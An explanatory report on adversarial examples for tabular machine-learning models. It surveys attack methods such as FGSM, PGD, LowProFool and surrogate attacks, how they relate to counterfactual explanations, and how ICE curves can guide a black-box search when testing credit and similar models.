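# Finding adversarial examples in tabular data with ICE curves and genetic algorithms

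## What is an adversarial example when the data are a table?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. The textbook cases are images. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions a 3-D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Models that work on tables have the same weakness, and banks, hospitals and network-security teams use them to decide on loans, diagnoses and suspected intrusions.

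Tabular data are arranged in rows and named columns, where each column has its own type, range and meaning. In a table of loan applications, each row is one applicant, and the columns might be age in whole years, yearly income in euros, employment status as one of a few fixed codes, the number of open loans, and the amount repaid last month. Adding 1 to income is a negligible change, but adding 1 to age means a year and adding 1 to open loans means another debt. In an image, a change of 1 is the same size in every entry, because each entry is the brightness of a pixel on one common scale.

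### From a row to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each row to a class, here "will repay" or "will default". It learns from past applicants whose outcome, called the row's true label, the bank already knows. For a new row x, the model computes a predicted probability of default, f(x), which the bank compares with a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank refuses an applicant at 0.51 and lends to one at 0.49. The decision boundary is the set of rows at which the decision changes. One could draw it on paper if the table had two columns, but with twenty one has to search for it.

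Many models for tables are gradient-boosted trees, which *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes briefly. A decision tree sends a row through a series of comparisons, each between the row's value in one column and a fixed number. The row goes left if its value is below that number and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a single value. Boosting builds many small trees in turn, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. To make a prediction, the model adds up the values of the leaves the row reaches and converts the sum, s, to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

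A made-up model with two trees illustrates the consequence. Tree A gives +0.8 if income is below €30,000 and −0.4 otherwise. Tree B gives −0.6 if the applicant has fewer than three open loans and +0.9 otherwise.

| Income | Open loans | Sum of leaves | Predicted probability of default | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | refuse |
| €29,999 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | refuse |
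| €30,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | refuse |
| €28,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | refuse |
| €30,000 | 2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | lend |

Nearly €2,000 of extra income leaves the prediction unchanged, and then one more euro moves it by 23 percentage points. The comparisons in a tree model divide the space of possible rows into boxes. The prediction is flat inside each box and jumps at the edges, so the function is piecewise constant. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) gives as a reason why plain gradient search, which follows the slope, is inefficient on trees.

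The toy model is also awkward because neither change gets the applicant the loan on its own, but the two together do. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports the same problem in real models. The paper's search starts from a row that already fools the model and moves it step by step towards the original. When the search could change only one feature at a time, it tended to get stuck, because several features together bound each leaf. On a model of handwritten digits, the one-feature search ended with changes averaging 0.229 in straight-line distance, about twice the 0.108 average for a search that swapped one leaf at a time.

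Finding the smallest possible change is harder still. The problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, again on handwritten digits, an exact solver took 375 seconds per example. Their approximate search took 0.237 seconds, but its largest change to any one feature was about twice the optimum.

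### The problem stated formally

Let x be the starting row, the real row whose values the search alters. Let t be the decision threshold, V the set of valid rows, c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′, and y the true label. For an applicant whom the bank refuses, and rightly so, the problem is

$$\min_{x' \in V} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < t \le f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y(x') = y(x).$$

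For an applicant whom the bank rightly accepts, the inequalities are reversed. The cost might be the number of columns changed, or the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread. V excludes rows that could not exist, such as rows with an age of 34.7 or a total that differs from the sum of its parts.

Everything here is easy to compute except y(x′), and most published definitions don't use it. Cascioli and colleagues call x′ adversarial if every feature has changed by less than a chosen limit, the model classified x correctly, and the predicted label has changed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) quotes the usual definition from image research, which compares the new prediction with the label of the original input. Both definitions rely on the distance limit to keep the true label fixed. That is reasonable for images,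 since a picture of a cat with slightly different pixels still shows a cat.

In a table, it is not reasonable to assume that a small change leaves the correct label the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an employment status that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column changes, but a bank would be right to refuse the new applicant. Similarly, suppose a search takes a customer who repaid €500 last month and sets the amount to zero, and the predicted probability of default rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The model may be right, since a customer who really stopped paying may well be heading for default. We can't check the prediction against an actual outcome, because the altered row describes a customer who does not exist.

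The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes two further complications in its formal set-up. The same input may carry either label with positive probability, and the function that gives the correct label has an additional value, 0, for nonsensical inputs. Both matter in lending. Of two applicants with identical rows, one may repay and the other default, so the "true label" of a row is at best a true probability. A row that describes a nineteen-year-old with twenty years of employment is nonsensical, so it has no true label.

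The true label stays the same when the altered row is a false record of the same person. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The false claim doesn't change her finances or her ability to repay. If the altered row is instead a true record of a different person, somebody has to judge whether the label would change.

Some researchers would drop the condition that the true label stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues report an argument by Kireev and colleagues that a threat is real whenever the adversary reaches the goal with a feasible row, even if the true label changes. This is persuasive for a security team concerned with losses, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether the model is wrong, because every sensible change of prediction in response to less favourable data would then count as a fault. Only 6 of the 53 studies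 that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed considered whether the true label was preserved.

### Attacking a model and testing one

People who debug models use the term more loosely. In *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, Hall and Burt (2019) describe an adversarial example search as a systematic hunt for rows that draw "strange or striking responses" from a model. In their example, a credit-default model predicts very high probabilities of default when the two most recent card payments are low. This may not be an adversarial example under the strict definition, since low payments are a plausible warning sign, but someone who knows credit ought to examine it.

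The looser meaning goes with a different use, in which an attacker wants a single row that works. The attacker controls only some of the fields, may see only the final decision, and has to worry about queries (requests to the model for a prediction) because the owner can limit or notice them. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who gets a payment past a detector by changing the amount from 100 to 101 euros.

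A tester usually has access to the model and can send it as many rows as computing resources allow. The tester can also change columns that an applicant could not, and is more interested in a region of odd rows than in a single one. Hall and Burt therefore classify the search as sensitivity analysis, alongside plots of how predictions respond to each variable, and treat security audits separately.

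An attacker and a tester can use the same search program. A black-box search uses only the model's predictions, not its parameters or gradients. An outside attacker often has to search this way. A tester may choose to, even with access to the model's internals, because a black-box search works on any model, including tree-based ones.

### The same search, run to explain a decision

Suppose now that the refused applicant asks what would have got her the loan. One possible answer, in Freiesleben's example, is a salary €5,000 a year higher and one outstanding loan fewer. This is a counterfactual explanation: the closest alternative row that would have received a different decision. The usual way to find one is to solve

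$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}),$$

where d measures how far the row has moved, d′ measures how far the prediction still is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers who look for adversarial examples solve the same problem.

The overlap can be exact. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared a standard counterfactual method with two well-known attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, on models that are linear near the starting row. If the model's score there is w·x + b and the target score is s, then for suitable settings all three methods add the same vector to the row:

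$$\frac{s - (w \cdot x + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

This is the straight line to the decision boundary. The derivation requires a local slope w, which a tree ensemble does not have, so the formula does not apply to trees, although the problem is related.

Freiesleben collects several views on how adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, considered an adversarial example to be a counterfactual, though often one that describes a situation that could not occur. Browne and Swift argued that the two are mathematically the same and differ only in whether the features mean something to a person. Others said that they differ in their aims, because an explanation should show the change while an attack should hide it.

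Freiesleben's own answer is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He argues that the two must differ because one could still generate counterfactuals for a perfect classifier, but it would have no adversarial examples. He adds that, as a lesser difference, a counterfactual has to be the *closest* alternative, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

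Later papers disagree about what separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) returns to purpose, with adversarial examples meant to harm a model and counterfactuals meant to help people understand it. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) distinguishes them only by fidelity to the data distribution, which should be high for counterfactuals and low for adversarial examples. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues cite Freiesleben but classify the rows they train on by how far a search has progressed. They treat a row as a counterfactual once it reaches a set probability for the target class, and they reuse the unfinished rows from earlier in the search as adversarial examples.

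For tables, Freiesleben's criterion seems the best of these. Purpose cannot define an adversarial example, because the same row can inform an applicant and help a fraudster. Requiring low fidelity would exclude the applicant with the invented pets, whose row may look ordinary. But Freiesleben's criterion depends on true labels, which he admits are expensive to obtain or unknown. A search that uses only predictions can therefore show that a row has crossed the threshold, but not whether it is an adversarial example or describes a different customer whom the model has classified correctly.

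### How the published methods divide

Dyrmishi and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of attacks on tabular models. They collected papers in February and March 2025 and kept 53 studies, which contain 61 distinct attacks. Thirty-two of the attacks need no access to the model's internals. The reviewers sort the attacks by how each one finds the altered row.

| Type | How it finds the altered row | Number in the review's text | Number itemised in its tables |
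|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | follows the derivative of the model's loss | 19 | 19 |
| Gradient-free | uses rules, or scores many altered rows by the model's output | 23 | 21 |
| Learning-based | trains another model, usually a neural network, to produce altered rows | 15 | 14 |
| Hybrid | combines methods of different types | 6 | 6 |

The numbers in the text add up to 63 and those in the tables to 60, but the stated total is 61. The proportions are still clear enough.

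Six of the attacks in the review, or about one in ten, use a genetic algorithm, which breeds better candidates from a population of altered rows. Three are gradient-free attacks that the review labels as genetic: CoEvA2 for credit scoring, MOEVA for tables in general, and one for network intrusion detection. The other three are hybrids with a genetic component.

The count depends partly on how papers describe their methods, because the reviewers included only those that introduced a new adversarial attack on tabular models. This leaves out searches presented as counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben had already listed evolutionary algorithms, which include genetic algorithms, as a common black-box method in research on both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations.

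## Why do the methods used on images and text not carry over to tables?

Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks that classify images or text. These networks are built from functions that have a slope almost everywhere, so a program can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel would affect the output. The best-known methods use this slope to choose what to change. Others use a generator that has learned what real data look like, or swap words for others with similar meanings. Many models for tables have no useful slope, and the values in a table have no ready-made synonyms.

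### Following the slope on images

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers misread pictures after changes too small to see. They found the changes with a general-purpose optimiser, which was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

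L is the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the label y. The gradient ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss for each pixel, and the sign function reduces each slope to +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a non-zero slope therefore changes by exactly ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

Suppose a logistic regression takes four pixel values as input and computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄. The sigmoid function turns s into p, the probability of the correct class. The loss is −log p, so its slope for each pixel is −(1 − p) times that pixel's weight.

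| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Sign | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Altered, ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The score falls by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8), and the prediction flips. That sum grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels and the same average absolute weight, changing each pixel by only 0.01 would move the score by 15.7. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the method with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

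They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends between them than in a random direction. This makes the explanation doubtful for deep networks, but small changes still add up in linear models. With twenty columns instead of 784 pixels, a change of 0.01 in each would move the score by only 0.4, so a search on a table usually can't rely on many invisible changes adding up.

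FGSM measures the slope only once, at the original image, and in a network the slope changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of size α and measures the slope again at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

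S is the set of allowed changes, and the projection Π moves a point outside this set back to the nearest allowed point. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, pixel 1 in the example would go from 0.60 to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48, and the projection would put it back to 0.50. On a logistic regression, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change, but on a neural network it often finds a point with a higher loss.

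PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, in case one starting point leads to a poor result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which they took as evidence that no method using only gradients would do much better.

Training on such examples helps, but models built to resist attack still misclassify many altered images. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, was 46% accurate under their strongest attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, with listed accuracies under attack from 43.21% to 70.69%. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks and a widely accepted standard. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, *Adversarial robustness does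 not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier that gets 79.1% of ordinary pictures right and 53.1% when AutoAttack may change each colour value by up to 4/255.

### Learned generators and word substitution

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into candidate inputs, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. As each trains against the other, the generator's output comes to resemble real data. To produce adversarial examples, researchers also reward the generator when its output fools the classifier under attack. A trained generator can then produce new examples without searching for each one separately. But the reward normally reaches the generator as a gradient through the classifier, so the classifier must be differentiable, or the attacker must train a differentiable stand-in. *TabAttackBench*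 (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a GAN attack for tables by Zhou and colleagues that aims to preserve the statistical properties of the original data.

Text is closer to tables, because a word is a discrete choice and no word is a tiny step away from "dreadful". *Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits HotFlip with bringing gradients to bear on swaps of characters and words, and adds that a valid change has to preserve meaning and fluency as well as change the label. A popular later method, TextFooler, only needs the model's predictions. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out its steps:

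1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a film review has a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.55 without "dreadful", that word's importance is 0.35.
2. Look for replacements whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model has learned for a word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists.
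3. Replace words in order of importance until the predicted label changes.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that text classifiers are still vulnerable to word-level attacks generated by an evolutionary search.

The word-importance step would work on a bank's model if the tester replaced a column's value with a typical one. The synonym step is harder to adapt because it relies on embeddings, which are learned from huge amounts of shared text. No comparable resource exists for identifying which codes for housing type or loan purpose are near-equivalents in one bank's table.

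### What goes wrong in a table

A tree ensemble's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Since sign(0) = 0, FGSM returns the original row whatever the value of ε. PGD repeats the same step, so it doesn't change the row either.

One way around a tree's lack of gradients is to attack a different model. A soft decision tree replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, so a row goes partly down both branches and the output has a gradient. But a bank that uses ordinary trees learns only indirectly from an attack on soft ones. Another option is to attack a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the target's predictions. *Adversarial Examples*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes how Papernot and colleagues used this method against commercial image services, which misclassified up to 84% of the altered images.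 According to the chapter, the approach can also be used on models without gradients, such as decision trees.

Categorical columns are a problem even when the model has gradients. If a bank codes employment as 1 for employed, 2 for retired and 3 for self-employed, the derivative for that column depends on which number the bank happened to give each category. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call such a derivative arbitrary at best.

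The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. "Retired" becomes [0, 1, 0]. An FGSM step with ε = 0.3 might turn this into [0.3, 0.7, 0.3], which doesn't represent any category, and rounding turns it back into "retired". Changing the category, say to [1, 0, 0], always covers a straight-line distance of √2, however similar the two categories are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that a distance limit large enough to permit a change of category also permits very large changes to numerical values.

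In practice, the attacks mostly leave categorical entries unchanged. *TabAttackBench* tested five attacks on logistic regression and three kinds of neural network, using eleven tables. On the neural networks, in the tables with many categories, four of the attacks changed 0–1% of the categorical entries and 72–99% of the numerical ones. The fifth, PGD, changed about 50% of the categorical entries. *TabAttackBench* attributes this to PGD's projection step, but its random start, which disturbs every entry before the first gradient is computed, seems at least as likely a cause.

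Image methods that need no gradients have the same problem. BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJumpAttack start with a large change that already fools the model and shrink it while checking the prediction. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tried them on 1,000 records of network traffic. Each record has one connection state, so the one-hot entries for state should add up to 1,000. The altered records contained values as high as 247,739. Versions of the attacks that enforced the table's rules produced valid categories and took little extra time.

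Because columns have different units, a single ε makes little sense for the raw values. Researchers therefore rescale each numerical column, often to run from 0 to 1, but the size of the change that ε allows then depends on the extremes in the data. If ages run from 18 to 98 and incomes from zero to €1 million, ε = 0.3 allows changes of up to 24 years and €300,000. He and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD in the benchmark because success rates most often levelled off there. The limit for the CIFAR-10 models above is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A high success rate on a table may therefore only show that the model gives a different answer for a very different customer.

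Some columns, such as a patient's blood type, cannot change in real life, and others have missing values. In the intensive-care data that Mathov and colleagues used, nearly a quarter of the values were missing. They filled these in before the attack, so the gradient for a filled cell is calculated at a value that nobody recorded.

Columns also depend on one another. FGSM sets the direction of change for each column separately, so it can raise the total debt while lowering every loan that makes it up. Mathov and colleagues give the example of a year of birth later than the year of death. Each year is possible on its own, so checking the columns one by one would not catch the error. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) says that gradient attacks on tables can be highly effective but need realistic feasibility checks.

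The Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for changes that go against the usual correlations between columns, measures part of this problem. In the benchmark, nearly all the rows that FGSM and PGD produced from two tables, one of census records and one about criminal defendants, were outliers by this measure. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest point of the decision boundary, produced fewer outliers (20–51%).

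He, Stevens and colleagues tried to avoid outliers with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each row into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the row from them. Their search changes the compressed numbers, so the rebuilt row should keep the usual relations between columns. On one network trained on the census data, 51.0% of these attacks succeeded and 16.5% of the rows were outliers, compared with 95.8% and 78.2% for FGSM. On the German Credit data, which has just 1,000 rows, the autoencoder rebuilt only 74% of the categories correctly, and attacks that used it succeeded at most 18.1% of the time.

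The outlier figures depend heavily on how one measures them. On a table of electricity prices, the autoencoder paper by He and colleagues counts none of the FGSM rows as outliers, while the benchmark counts 60–88% of the rows from FGSM and related attacks. The benchmark measures distance in the original columns, while the autoencoder paper measures it in the autoencoder's compressed space, which probably makes rows the autoencoder produced look less like outliers.

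Finally, human perception doesn't provide a limit on how much a row can change. With images, the limit ε is meant to keep changes too small for a viewer to notice. In a row of loan data, anyone who compares the two versions can see even a change of one euro. The relevant test is whether a loan officer who sees only the altered row would become suspicious.

### LowProFool: weighting columns by importance

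Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, designed a gradient method with that loan officer in mind. They assumed that an expert checks income carefully but hardly glances at minor details such as the number of pets, an example Freiesleben also uses. The attack should therefore change columns that the expert considers unimportant but that affect the model's output.

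Their method, LowProFool, looks for a change r that minimises

$$g(r) = L(x + r,\, t) + \lambda \lVert v \odot r \rVert_p.$$

Here t is the class the attacker wants (elsewhere in this report, t is the decision threshold), and L is small when the model predicts that class. The vector v lists each column's importance, and v ⊙ r multiplies each change by the importance of its column. A larger λ increases the penalty for changing important columns. Ballet and colleagues used the absolute correlation between each column and the outcome as a substitute for an expert's opinion of its importance.

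The search starts at r = 0 and repeatedly moves r against the gradient of g. After each step, it clips every column to its range in the data. It returns the row with the smallest weighted change among those that cross the decision boundary.

Ballet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four credit datasets and attacked 250 rows per dataset.

| Dataset | Success: LowProFool | Success: DeepFool | Success: FGSM | Weighted change: LowProFool | Weighted change: DeepFool |
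|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool had a smaller weighted change than DeepFool on every dataset, but only LowProFool minimises that quantity. Without the weights, its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's. No loan officer looked at any of the rows, but on the Australian data LowProFool's weighted change was about four times the distance from a row to its nearest neighbour, so those rows can hardly be called slight variants.

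FGSM can flip predictions on tables, although often only by producing implausible rows. In the autoencoder paper, it succeeded on 90.5–100% of German Credit rows, depending on the model. These results don't support the earlier conclusion by Ballet and colleagues, who got poor results with FGSM and judged it unsuccessful on tables. The two experiments prepared the data differently, and the later one allowed changes of up to half a column's range.

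LowProFool does not solve the problem of categories. In their experiments, Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories and treated other discrete columns as continuous. The algorithm clips values but does not round them, so an applicant's number of pets could become 2.4. Ballet and colleagues say that gradient-based methods such as theirs "show limits when it comes to discrete features".

### Keeping the categories

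Mathov and colleagues kept the categories and attacked through a surrogate. They first trained an embedding network that turns each mixed row into a short list of continuous numbers, placing rows with the same outcome close together. This gives the values in a table something like the embeddings that text methods take from language models. A small classifier on top completes the surrogate. The search then works in the original columns:

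1. Find the column with the steepest gradient, leaving out immutable columns and any already chosen.
2. Compute a step for all the columns chosen so far.
3. Move each altered value to one that its column allows, such as a whole number or an existing code.
4. Stop if the surrogate's prediction is now wrong, and otherwise choose another column.

The researchers tested this on 500 rows each from datasets of home-loan applications, intensive-care records and Airbnb listings. For the Airbnb listings, the model predicts the price. They then gave the successful rows to three tree-based models trained on the same task.

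| Dataset | Columns changed, on average | Success on the surrogate | Also fooled gradient-boosted trees | Also fooled a random forest | Also fooled a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 2.27 of 52 | 98.2% | 38.3% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Intensive care | 3.51 of 126 | 94.4% | 27.0% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| Airbnb | 5.28 of 157 | 99.8% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% |

More than half of the changes were to categorical columns, so gradients can handle categories if the model has a good embedding. When the search chose columns by their importance to the target trees instead of by the surrogate's gradient, the share of examples that also fooled the trees rose to between 30% and 61%.

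Mathov and colleagues conclude that models for mixed-type tables are as susceptible to adversarial examples as models for images. Their results support this for neural networks, but less so for trees, which they consider the more likely choice for such data. In eight of the nine comparisons with trees, more than half of the rows still failed to fool the model after the adjustment. The trees may still be vulnerable, because a search that queries them directly might find rows that the search on the surrogate missed. Step 3 checks each column separately, so it does not rule out impossible combinations of values.

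### Where the contrast is weaker

Zero gradients are a problem with tree models, not with tables in general. Neural networks for tables have gradients, and some newer gradient attacks build a table's rules into their steps. A gradient method is a good first choice for testing such a network because a single gradient gives a direction for every numerical column.

Searches that use only a model's predictions also work on images. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, and *Adversarial Examples* describes how Su, Vargas and Sakurai fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, using a related method called differential evolution. In their search, each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search might start with 400 candidates, and it makes each new one by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. It stops when a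 candidate changes the predicted class or after a set number of rounds.

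## What does an ICE curve show, and how can it direct a search?

In a black-box search on tabular data, the tester has to choose which columns to change without a gradient as a guide. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves can narrow the choice with little computation. To draw one, the tester takes a real row, varies the value in one column while keeping the others fixed, and records the model's prediction for each value. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the curves as a way to study any model from its predictions.

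Write x with the subscript i,−j for row i without its value in column j. The ICE curve for row i and feature j is then

$$\text{ICE}_{i,j}(z) = f(z, x_{i,-j}),$$

where z runs over a grid of values for feature j. Goldstein and colleagues use the values that occur in the data, so a column of whole numbers stays whole and a category keeps a valid code. A shorter grid saves queries, but on a tree model it can step over a narrow box in which the prediction is different.

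The average of the curves of n rows is called partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in 2001:

$$\text{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z, x_{i,-j}).$$

The two-tree loan model from earlier shows how an individual curve can differ from the average. For an applicant with three open loans, the income curve stays at 0.85 up to €30,000, then drops to 0.62. For an applicant with two open loans, it drops from 0.55 to 0.27 at the same income. The average of the two curves drops from 0.70 to 0.45, crossing the decision threshold of 0.5, even though no income would get the first applicant a loan.

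### Opposite effects that cancel

The average can also be flat when every single curve is steep. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows from the formula

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2 \cdot [X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each X is a random number between −1 and 1. If X₃ is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. If X₃ is positive, Y rises by 5. They fitted gradient-boosted trees to the data, and the partial dependence on X₂ was almost a horizontal line. The ICE curves formed a cross, with about half of them rising and half falling.

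They found something similar in a clinical trial of treatments for depression, using 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model used the treatment and 37 other characteristics to predict each patient's symptom score after 15 weeks. Switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted score on average, but it changed individual patients' scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

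With so few patients, a flexible model might produce such a pattern by chance. Goldstein and colleagues therefore generated 19 more plots from artificial data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. They judged that the real plot stood out among the 20, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. A tester can often skip this step, because an interaction in a bank's model affects the bank's decisions whether or not it reflects how customers behave.

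Two variants make such patterns easier to see. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its own value at a reference point z*, usually the smallest or largest value in the column:

$$f(z, x_{i,-j}) - f(z^*, x_{i,-j}).$$

Centring the curves makes them all meet at zero, so their shapes are easier to compare. In a model of Boston house prices, the centred curves for the age of the homes differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. But centring removes the level of the prediction, so a tester needs the original plot to see whether a curve crosses the decision threshold.

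A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, the curves all have the same slope at each value of the feature. Where the slopes differ, there is an interaction. In the simulated data, the slopes for X₃ differed mainly where X₃ was between −0.025 and 0.025, near the point where the effect of X₂ changes direction. A tree model has no useful slope, so it is more practical to plot the change between neighbouring grid values. Either plot shows where a finer grid would justify the extra queries.

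### Ranking features by how much their curves move

Thousands of curves are too many to inspect by eye. One existing method ranks features by the standard deviation of their partial dependence curves, which is zero for a flat curve. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) instead compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average over the rows, so rising and falling curves no longer cancel. They tested this on Goldstein and colleagues' formula without the noise, using 10,000 curves.

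| Feature | Standard deviation of the average curve | Average standard deviation of the single curves | Spread of those standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| X₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| X₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

X₁ is the most important feature by the average curve, although its effect is by far the smallest. The new measure ranks X₂ and X₃ well above X₁. The two measures agree for X₁, which has no interactions, so a gap between them is a sign that a feature interacts with another, though neither measure identifies which one.

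The spread in the last column can also reveal interactions, since it is large when a feature matters much more for some rows than for others. It is zero for X₂, despite that feature's strong interaction, because the X₂ curves are all equally steep and differ only in direction. Palar and colleagues also measure changes of direction by correlating each curve with the average curve, but they don't calculate this when the average curve is nearly flat, as it is here. The gap between 0.003 and 2.908 is therefore the only numerical evidence of the interaction.

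The measure uses the same predictions as partial dependence, so it needs no extra queries. Palar and colleagues designed it for engineering models. In one that predicts the drag on a wing section, raising one shape coefficient increased the drag at positive angles of attack and reduced it at smaller ones.

When searching for adversarial examples, it is better to sort the individual curves than to average over rows, because an average can hide the one customer for whom a feature has a very large effect. It is also better to sort by range, the difference between a curve's highest and lowest prediction, than by standard deviation, which understates the narrow spikes a tester hopes to find. A curve of ten values that jumps by 0.5 at just one of them has a standard deviation of 0.16, while one that steps up by 0.5 halfway along has a standard deviation of 0.26, although both have a range of 0.5.

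### From curves to a search

Hall (2019) uses the curves in this way in a worked notebook on credit-card default. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns, help him decide which curves to draw, and the curves then guide a search for adversarial examples. Written as a general procedure, an ICE-guided search has five steps:

1. Sort the rows by predicted probability and choose a few from across the range, for instance one from each tenth.
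2. Draw an ICE curve for every feature of each chosen row.
3. Pick out the curves that cross the decision threshold or have a large gap between their highest and lowest predictions.
4. Take a row with several such curves and query combinations of values for those features together.
5. Discard rows that break the table's rules, and ask someone who knows the subject whether the remaining predictions are wrong.

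The data in Hall's notebook have 23 input columns. With ten values per column, the number of queries for one row depends on how many columns change at once.

| What the tester varies | Calculation | Queries for one row |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 23 × 10 | 230 |
| Every pair of features | 253 × 10² | 25,300 |
| Every set of three | 1,771 × 10³ | 1,771,000 |
| All 23 features together | 10²³ | 10²³ |

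Querying the full grid would take about three billion years at a million queries a second. Drawing all the curves for ten rows takes 2,300 queries, and trying every combination of four chosen features for one row takes another 10,000. A tester who can run the model locally can easily make these 12,300 queries, but an outside attacker would struggle to send a bank that many loan applications.

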